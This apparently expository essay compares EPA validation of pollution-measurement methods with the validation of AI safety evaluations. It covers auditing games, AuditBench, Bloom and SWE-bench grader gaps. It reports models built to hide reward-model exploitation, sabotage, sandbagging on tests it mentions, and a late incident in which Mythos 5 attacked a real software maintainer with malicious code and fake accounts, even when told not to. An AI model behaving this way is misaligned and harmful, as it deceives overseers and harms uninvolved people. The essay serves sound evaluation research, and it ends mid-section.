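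*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. After allowing for random error, the changes correlated at 0.74 to 0.83, but state tests showed 0.05 standard deviations more improvement every two years. At that rate, the gap would reach 0.25 standard deviations in a decade, well above the typical error in the district estimates.

Even so, Reardon and colleagues found that adjusted state results sometimes estimated the true change in NAEP scores better than NAEP's own published results. NAEP tests only about 1,750 students per state in each grade and subject, so its two-year changes are noisy. A biased but steady test can therefore usefully replace a noisy reference if researchers know the bias. To know it, they have to keep running both tests, and the tests have to stay the same. Only 64 percent of the two-year periods had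 comparable state scores at both ends.

### Assumptions an AI evaluator would have to defend

An evaluator who applied the Hui-Walter method to two AI safety tests would have to argue that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Two tests that use the same automated grader, or similar published questions, could miss the same dangerous models. So could two quite different tests, if a model recognised both as tests and deliberately did badly. Dividing models into dangerous and safe is also a problem, because hacking ability is a matter of degree. Some models would fall close to any cut-off, and both tests would tend to misjudge them.

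The evaluator would need to find two groups of models, one with a larger share of dangerous ones, and show that each test was equally accurate in both. The obvious way to get a larger share is to choose newer, more capable models, but accuracy could then differ between the groups, because these models may also be better at recognising tests or need more skilled testers to bring out their abilities. There are also few models, and several versions of one model would not count as independent samples.

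Equating would require evidence that both tests measure the same ability with similar random error, and that scores convert in the same way for models from different developers. If one test had more random error, a developer whose model was likely to fail would have a reason to choose it. The conversion would also need regular checks, because developers might train their models for whichever test had legal consequences, much as schools prepared students for high-stakes tests.

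The district research is of limited help because a regulator usually has to decide about one model. A link that accurately predicted the average score of a generation of models could still be wrong about the model awaiting approval. Following the FDA's example, an evaluator could report how often a new test gave the same verdict as an existing one, and on which models, without claiming that either was accurate.

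False alarms should be easier to measure than missed dangers. Hui and Walter also tried a simpler method, which treats the standard test as correct and estimates the new test's false positives in the group with little disease and its false negatives in the group with a lot. It gave rates of 1.7 percent for false positives and 3.4 percent for false negatives, close to the 1.6 and 3.1 percent from their own method. AI evaluators can easily find models too weak to be dangerous, such as GPT-2, and count the false alarms on them. Estimating missed dangers would require models already known to be dangerous, or test material in which the evaluators had hidden something for the method to find.

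## Testing a method on samples whose content is known

Evaluators who hide something in the test material know what a method should find, so they can judge the method without a reference method. The EPA has accepted tests of this kind for industrial emissions since 1992. AI researchers do something similar when they train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether an auditing method can discover the misbehavior.

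### EPA Method 301

Part 53 covers monitors for outdoor air, while Method 301 covers ways of measuring pollution at its source, in exhaust gas, wastewater or sludge. A company that has to measure its emissions with an official method can use Method 301 to show that another method works. It can also use Method 301 where no validated method exists. The EPA created it to check new tests for hazardous air pollutants, according to EPA's *Revisions to Method 301*. The current version, in the eCFR's *Method 301*, has three routes:

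| Route | Samples | What testers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a validated method | 24, in six sets of four | Two samples by each method in every set |
| Analyte spiking | 24, in six sets of four | Two samples with a known amount of pollutant added and two without |
| Isotopic spiking | 12, all spiked | The amount added and the amount found |

Comparison with a validated method involves sampling with both methods side by side, much like the field test in Part 53. The spiking routes need no second method. Isotopic spiking adds a version of the pollutant containing a different isotope, which an instrument such as a mass spectrometer can distinguish from the pollutant already in the sample.

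Testers add about as much pollutant as the emission limit allows, which checks the method at the level where errors matter most. They buy the pollutant from an independent supplier, with a certificate tracing its concentration to a national standards body. If the method traps a gas in a solution or on a solid, they add the gas as close as possible to the tip of the sampling probe, so that it passes through nearly the whole apparatus. The Jacobs-Hochheiser calibration lacked this check. If the method collects air in a bag or canister, they add the pollutant to the container after sampling, so the test cannot detect losses in the probe.

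For analyte spiking, EPA's *Method 301* (2018) gives this formula for each set of four samples:

difference = mean of spiked samples − mean of unspiked samples − amount added

The bias is the average of the six differences. Testers check whether it could be due to chance:

t = size of bias ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √6)

If t is no more than 2.571, the bias is not statistically significant and the method passes this part. If t is higher, the result depends on how large the bias is as a share of the amount added:

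- Up to 10 percent, the method is acceptable for use at many sites.
- Between 10 and 30 percent, a company can use it only at the site where the test took place, and must multiply every later reading by a correction factor of 1 ÷ (1 + bias ÷ amount added).
- Above 30 percent, the method fails.

The method must also be precise enough that the standard deviation of the spiked samples is at most 20 percent of their mean. A method intended for many sites also needs ruggedness testing, in which testers deliberately vary conditions such as temperature and sampling rate. A well-planned design can test the effects of seven conditions in only eight experiments.

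### A worked example

Suppose the emission limit is 20 parts per million (ppm), and testers add 20 ppm to half the samples. These invented results are for a method that reads too low:

| Set | Unspiked mean (ppm) | Spiked mean (ppm) | Difference (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 22.4 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 24.0 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 21.4 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 22.5 | −2.6 |
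| 6 | 6.0 | 22.4 | −3.6 |

The bias is −3.0 ppm and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.61 ppm, so t is about 12, far above the critical value of 2.571. Because the bias is 15 percent of the amount added, the method can be used only at this site. The correction factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.15), or 1.18, so a reading of 17 ppm is corrected to 20 ppm. If the 12 spiked samples have a standard deviation of 1.1 ppm, that is 5 percent of their mean, well within the precision limit.

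Noisy methods pass the significance test more easily. With six sets, a bias passes if it is no larger than about 1.05 times the standard deviation of the differences. If that standard deviation were 3 ppm instead of 0.61 ppm, a method could read 3.1 ppm too low, slightly worse than the bias in the example, and still pass without correction.

Analyte spiking also can't detect a constant error. If another gas in the exhaust adds 4 ppm to every reading, it raises the spiked and unspiked readings equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error. The method would measure the added pollutant correctly but still show 4 ppm at a plant that emits none. Detecting the error requires a sample known to contain none of the pollutant, or a comparison with a validated method that the other gas doesn't affect.

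When a pollutant is too toxic or reactive to add to a sample, Method 301 lets testers use a surrogate, a safer compound with similar properties, if they satisfy the EPA that it behaves like the pollutant. AI evaluators also need surrogates, but they have much less evidence that theirs behave like what they stand in for.

### Models with planted behaviours

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour. In an auditing game, people who don't know what the behaviour is try to find it.

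Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained one such model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. In 2025, they had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic later released a copy of the experiment based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, so that others could try their own methods on it.

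The game shows that skilled people with good tools can find a concealed objective. But all four teams examined the same model, so the game is weak evidence of how often they would succeed with other behaviours. The teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, which is one reason researchers have turned to automated auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one AI agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another wrote tests for specified behaviours, and 88 percent of the tests measured what they were supposed to.

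These figures concern missed behaviours. Measuring false alarms also requires models with nothing planted in them, just as a chemist needs clean samples. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) included such models in a test of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This was a fairly easy test because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

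### AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger set of test models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents describing it. They then used two kinds of further training to make the models less likely to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

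An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. Some of the average success rates were:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
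| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra information sometimes made the auditing agent perform worse. Models under the honesty tool often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time on false leads. When given the Petri summaries, the agent relied on them too heavily and explored less on its own. A regulator would therefore have to approve a whole procedure, including the agent that uses the tools, because a tool that works well alone may not help the agent.

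The scoring does not penalise false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses as long as the tenth is right. Anyone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random and succeed 71 percent of the time (10 ÷ 14), a higher rate than the best tool achieved, without examining any of the models. The list is now public, so an approval test would need new behaviours that applicants had not seen.

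An approval test would also need models that were not used to develop the method. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models covering six of the 14 behaviours, and their published results cover all 14. This is reasonable for research that compares tools, but a company seeking approval could improve its score by tuning its method on the test models.

### The validation of Bloom

Auditors search for unknown behaviours, but many evaluations measure how often a model shows a behaviour the evaluator has already named. Anthropic's tool Bloom builds such evaluations from a description of the behaviour. It generates scenarios, runs conversations with the model and has another AI model score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations scoring 7 or more.

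Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Bloom* that they lack ground truth, since nobody generally knows how common a behaviour is in a given model. They therefore tested Bloom on ten planted quirks. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with a model instructed to show it and 50 with the same model without those instructions, and repeated this three times. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks.

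The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. Bloom was probably right, and the supposedly clean sample was contaminated. A chemist would face the same problem if the exhaust already contained so much pollutant that adding more did not change the reading. AI evaluators therefore have to check their controls as carefully as their planted models.

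The test also establishes less about Bloom than Method 301 does about a chemical method. A chemist knows how much pollutant is in the spike and can calculate what percentage the method recovers. Gupta and colleagues knew which version had the instructions, but not how often it should show the quirk, so they could check only that it scored higher. If Bloom reported a rate of 40 percent, this experiment could not show whether the true rate was 20 or 60. To test that, researchers would need models that show a behaviour at several known rates, including the rate at which a regulator would act.

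The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, though the researchers had refined the instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. The results also depend on which model conducts the conversations. For a quirk in which a model becomes steadily more enthusiastic, the planted and ordinary versions differed by about 6 points when most models conducted the conversations, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. So approval of a tool like Bloom would have to specify which models it uses, and a new version of one of them could change the results.

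### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a method finds every planted behaviour in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a method that misses a few cases can get lucky. If it misses a share *m* of all cases, the probability of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

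95% upper limit on miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent cases, all found | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that misses 10 percent of cases, for example, has just under a 5 percent chance of finding all 29. For larger numbers of cases, the miss rate that gives a 5 percent chance of finding them all is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

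If a method misses one of 59 cases instead of none, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 5 to 7.8 percent. Keeping the limit at 5 percent with one miss requires 93 cases. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours could have a miss rate as high as 61 percent. The three saboteurs that Anthropic's audit caught are consistent with a miss rate of up to 63 percent. The same formula applies to false alarms on clean models, where two models that passed give an upper limit of 78 percent on the false-alarm rate.

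These limits hold only if the cases are independent, meaning that success on one does not make success on another more likely. Variants of one model usually are not independent, because a method that can spot flattery in one will probably spot it in a copy with slightly different training. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across the four models that had it. It found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The outcome depended heavily on the behaviour, so testing four models with the same behaviour provides much less information than testing four different behaviours.

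Repeating the training adds even less. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models three times, with the training data in a different order each time. For most of the models, the three versions were almost equally easy to detect. A company that submitted three such versions would have tested its method on little more than one case.

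A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. For 56 models in groups of four:

effective number of cases = 56 ÷ (1 + 3 × correlation within a group)

A perfect score on all 56 would put the upper limit at about 5 percent if there were no correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would leave effectively 22 cases and a limit of about 12 percent, and perfect correlation would leave 14 cases and a limit of 19 percent. Counting all 16 runs on each model as separate cases would give 896 cases and a badly misleading limit of 0.3 percent. A perfect score gives no way to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count behaviours, and even 14 may be too many when all of them are in the same base model.

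The calculation also assumes that the planted cases are a random sample of the cases the method will be used on. Chemists can come close to this, since the pollutant they add is the same substance as the one in the exhaust. AI researchers can't draw such a sample, because nobody has a list of the dangerous behaviours that future models might develop. A miss rate below 5 percent on planted behaviours therefore doesn't establish the miss rate on other behaviours.

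### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Critics object that training a model on a single behaviour may leave traces that ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in 33 models. They compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, with those of the original model. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without it, which could ask the models up to 50 questions, identified the subject for 39 percent.

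When the researchers applied the same technique to broad chat training, they found little or no trace. A tool that relies on these traces could therefore score very well on planted behaviours and miss one that emerged gradually in ordinary training. The tool also needs a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which an auditor may not have.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by using different training methods to give models the same quirk. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Detection still varied widely with the training method. Their most realistic method worked the quirk into the data from one stage of the model's original training. Two of the four detection tools did worst or second worst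 on models trained this way in almost every comparison.

Another 96 models learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. An activation oracle, an AI model that describes another model's activations in words, identified the quirk 16 percent of the time in imitators that had learned from trained models, compared with 41 percent in models trained directly. AuditBench shows a similar spread. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

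The obvious remedy, mixing unrelated material into the training data, gave inconsistent results. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the traces. Szablewski and colleagues ran eight comparisons. Mixing made quirks harder for the oracle to find in two, made them easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their written reasoning less like the original model's. When the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler method, the models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to have rules that became easier to find with the logit lens, which translates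 a model's activations into words. In 19 of the models from the Italian food study and its companion quirks, those with better general knowledge were again easier to read with this tool (correlation 0.76). But those 19 share three quirks and one base model, so the correlation rests on few independent cases.

Results on planted behaviours may therefore not carry over to natural ones, as the objection says, but the error can go in either direction and depends on the tool. As with the T640 in smoke, a regulator could not apply a fixed correction, such as assuming that a method will do 20 percent worse on natural behaviours. It could instead ask applicants to plant each behaviour in several ways and report the worst result along with the average, much as the EPA requires a monitor to pass at every test site.

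### Testing on behaviours that nobody planted

The best reply to the objection is to try the method on behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this on a small scale. Their method gives a model a little training on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small random share of its adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily. They measure this as:

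recovered behaviour = score after limited training ÷ score after full training

The researchers began with five planted behaviours, each in a model paired with a control that lacked it. Ten simpler techniques could not distinguish the models from their controls, but limited training did so for all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, though the researchers had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly.

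Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other researchers had earlier searched for and found prompts that made it pretend to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5 percent of the parameters change, the model reached 64 percent of the fully trained score for faking code runs and none of it for the other two behaviours. In a similar test, Google's Gemma 3, which was already known to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so more easily than two models not known for it.

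This is encouraging evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural behaviours, but two natural behaviours are far too few to estimate a miss rate. The auditor must also suspect a particular behaviour in advance. The share of parameters that worked best was 3 to 10 percent for most of the planted behaviours, but 15 to 25 percent when the researchers compared Gemma with other models. An approval test would have to fix that share beforehand, because an applicant who could choose it after seeing the results would find it easier to pass. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

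The Anthropic agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found behaviours in Claude 4 that had not been planted, including what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that the agent can find natural behaviours, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

As auditors discover more behaviours that nobody planted, they could collect the models that have them and test new methods on those models. The collection would still over-represent behaviours that existing methods can find. If every current method misses a certain kind of behaviour, for instance because the models that have it recognise when they are being tested, the collection will contain no examples of it, and a new method could get a perfect score without being tested on it.

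## Comparing AI evaluations side by side

Planted behaviours let evaluators judge a method without comparing it to a second one. AI researchers have also tried the equivalent of a collocated comparison in biology, software and automated grading. Each time, they compared a quick measurement with a slower one that was closer to what people care about, such as whether a novice can do the laboratory work or whether a programmer would accept the code.

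### A laboratory trial of AI help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human help for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

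| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, the three core tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Of the three differences in the table, only the last is statistically significant, and that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out.

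Other results favoured AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen in advance.

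Written benchmarks had suggested a larger effect, since the leading models outscored experts on questions about biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the predicted gap did not appear.

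The benchmarks may still have measured the models' knowledge correctly. Experts write the benchmark questions in the right technical terms, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. For one task, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Some of the work also depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

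### Could a trial be the reference?

The trial is closer to the real danger than any written test, but it is too imprecise to be a reference method like the EPA's filter. Its planners had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The true rates were much lower. By a similar calculation, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. This trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and one with 700 people would take more than four times as much.

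A trial also produces only one result, while the EPA requires at least 115 paired readings to approve a continuous PM2.5 monitor. Participants could switch between models from three companies, so the result is not a score for any single model. To find out how well a benchmark predicts uplift, researchers would need separate trials of many models.

Trials are slow compared with AI development. The laboratory work ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated almost six months later. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5. By September 2026 the company had reached GPT-6 Astra, the subject of *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models.

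Fair control groups may also become harder to find. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up software developers, but reported in February that the method had become unreliable (METR, 2026). Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. AI helped less with the remaining tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

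Trials could still provide an occasional check on cheaper tests, much as European operators keep running filter samplers at some of their sites. This is easier with AI than with air in one respect. Two air monitors have to sample at the same time because the air changes, but a developer can store a model unchanged, so an evaluator could run a new benchmark on exactly the models that people used in an old trial.

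### Automated tests and code reviewers

Comparing evaluations takes less time in software, because an expert can review a piece of code much faster than a novice can learn laboratory work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether it works. METR (2026) compared the grader's results with the judgement of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without being told which fixes came from AI.

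The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted in the past. They approved only 68 percent of them. Maintainers are therefore a noisy reference, and METR adjusted for this by treating 68 percent as a perfect score:

adjusted approval rate = share of AI fixes approved ÷ 0.68

The automated grader's pass rate averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate even after the adjustment, and the gap was 35 points without it.

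The adjusted gap also varied by project, just as the T640's bias varied by site. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. However, Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's large gap may reflect a strict reviewer.

METR also expressed both measures as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a person would need to do the task.

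| Model, oldest first | Automated grader | Maintainers | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. But the ratios differ so much that one conversion factor is unlikely to fit every model. GPT-5 has the largest ratio, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The automated tests check whether code works, and largely don't measure how well it is written. If the difference between models is real, the two measures can't be equated, because equating requires one formula that works for every group.

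The comparison was also incomplete, because maintainers reviewed few of the fixes that the grader had rejected. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected the rest. It checked 31 of the rejected fixes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the grader had rejected a valid solution. But those 31 were not a random sample, and OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. In a fuller comparison, reviewers would see a random sample of the failures as well as the passes.

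Reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and each model had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to criticism. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. For deciding whether to approve a substitute test, though, the result shows clearly enough that the grader's pass rate is a poor estimate of how many fixes a maintainer would accept.

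### A rule for replacing human graders

METR measured the gap between two methods but did not set a limit on its size. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes an explicit pass rule for the related decision of whether an AI model can replace people who label or grade text.

At least three people and the AI label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining people. This gives two figures, and ties count towards both:

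AI's score = share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the person

person's score = share of items on which the person does at least as well as the AI

The AI beats that person if its score is higher than the person's score minus a margin, ε, by more than chance would explain. Researchers choose the margin to reflect how much cheaper the AI is. To allow for chance, they calculate:

t = (person's score − AI's score − ε) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

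Here *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A strongly negative t favours the AI. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the AI may replace the human graders if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the AI does better than one person on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The AI's score is 80 percent and the person's is 85 percent. With a margin of 0.2, t is −2.5 and the AI wins, but with a margin of 0.1, t is −0.8 and it does not. The labels are the same in both cases, so the margin determines the outcome.

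Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. A company that could try all 24 combinations and submit the best would have a much better chance of passing by luck. A regulator would have to either require the company to name the model and prompt in advance or test the chosen combination on new items.

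The basic rule is also dangerous when harmful cases are rare, because it can accept a useless grader. Suppose that 5 of 100 transcripts show dangerous behaviour and that three people label all 100 correctly. A grader that calls every transcript safe ties with each person on 95 items and loses on 5. With a margin of 0.1, t is −2.3, and the grader counts as beating all three people even after the correction. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for datasets where one label is much more common than the other, and an AI safety regulator would need to require something like it.

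A newer test handles this example better. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measure agreement within a panel of human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then replace one person's label with the AI's on each item and measure agreement again. At the standard panel size, the AI passes if the results show with enough confidence that agreement has fallen by less than:

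allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the people)

The three people in the example agree perfectly, so the allowed loss is zero. Replacing one of them with the useless grader lowers agreement from 1 to about 0.48, and the grader fails. The test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, a requirement that is often impractical. Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models on 20 datasets. AI graders passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35 percent), and in 95 (47 percent) when each used its best prompting technique.

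The allowed loss grows as the human graders agree less. If their agreement is 0.6, the AI may lower it by 0.04, and if it is only 0.3, by 0.07. Careless graders are therefore easier for an AI to replace, although Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Both tests also treat the human graders' shared judgement as the standard. If people consistently overlook a subtle kind of deception, an AI that also overlooks it will pass.

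Neither margin is based on the harm a wrong grade could do. A regulator could instead derive the margin from an acceptable rate of wrong decisions, as the EPA did for monitors. For AI evaluations, the regulator would ask how many dangerous models would pass because the grader missed something.

### The joint testing exercises

The comparisons so far depend on an evaluation giving much the same result whoever runs it. Government AI institutes from several countries have run joint exercises to check this. In the first, they tested a model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, according to the US standards agency NIST. The first lesson in the write-up from Singapore's AI safety institute is that "small methodological differences can have a large impact".

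The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The third looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists the UK, Singapore and Japan as the leaders of that exercise.

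The results for agents were far worse than those for conversation. UK AISI reports that agents behaved safely in about 40 percent of the English tests. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. The best combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the earlier exercise on conversations.

This cannot be attributed to the change in task type alone, because the two exercises also used different models, topics and amounts of data, as UK AISI acknowledges. To separate the causes, the institutes would have to change one thing at a time or use a planned design like the ruggedness testing in Method 301. For an AI evaluation, the conditions to vary might include the wording of the prompt, the language, the platform and the model that grades the answers. Such experiments should be easier than those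 in chemistry, because evaluators can rerun the same model as often as they can afford.

Before approving any substitute, a regulator would need to check that different institutes get similar results from the reference test, just as the EPA's field test first requires the reference samplers to agree with one another. If two institutes following the same written instructions got pass rates of 40 and 55 percent, nobody could say whether a candidate test that gave 48 percent was biased.

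### Scores that rise together

Researchers often defend a new test by showing that its scores correlate strongly with those of an established one. A strong correlation across AI models is weak evidence that the two tests measure the same thing. Each generation of models tends to do better than the last on most capability tests, so almost any two tests will correlate if the comparison includes both old and new models.

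These invented scores show how misleading this can be:

| Model | Generation | Hacking test | Biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 26 |
| B | 1 | 26 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 50 | 56 |
| D | 2 | 56 | 50 |
| E | 3 | 80 | 86 |
| F | 3 | 86 | 80 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.97, and a line fitted through the scores has a slope of 0.97. Both figures would meet the EPA's limits for a continuous PM2.5 monitor. Yet in every generation, the model that is better at hacking is worse at biology. If a regulator restricted models that scored above 83, it would restrict only F under the hacking test and only E under the biology test. E and F are the newest models, the ones the regulator has to decide about.

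METR's time horizons show a similar pattern in real data. Across the five models, the automated and maintainer figures have a correlation of 0.63, mostly because the oldest model did badly on both measures and the newest did well on both. The three models in between rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Three imprecise estimates can't establish that the measures conflict, but the overall correlation doesn't show the reversal.

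The EPA guards against a similar effect by requiring a higher correlation at sites where concentrations vary a lot. An evaluator of AI models can go further and remove the trend by subtracting each generation's average from its scores. In the invented table, this changes the correlation from 0.97 to −1.

Removing the trend leaves little data. A correlation of 0.8 among six models from one generation has a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.98. Evaluators could learn more by choosing models that should score differently on the two tests. For example, a developer could train a model further on biology but not on hacking. If the hacking score rose as much as the biology score, the hacking test would probably be measuring something more general than hacking.

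### Asking a model and watching it act

Tests of behaviour show less of a shared trend, since newer models do not consistently behave better or worse than older ones. One of the clearest side-by-side comparisons of such tests resulted from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

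During the incident, the model wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report by the institute's own researchers, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

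This amounts to a collocated comparison of two ways of testing the same model with the same information, and the results were very different. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it still attacked in every run with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

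Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that the researchers tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would cause real harm. The questions cost a tiny fraction of what the simulation does, but they would have made these models look much safer than they were. The size of the gap also depended on how the questions were worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

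### When models recognise the test

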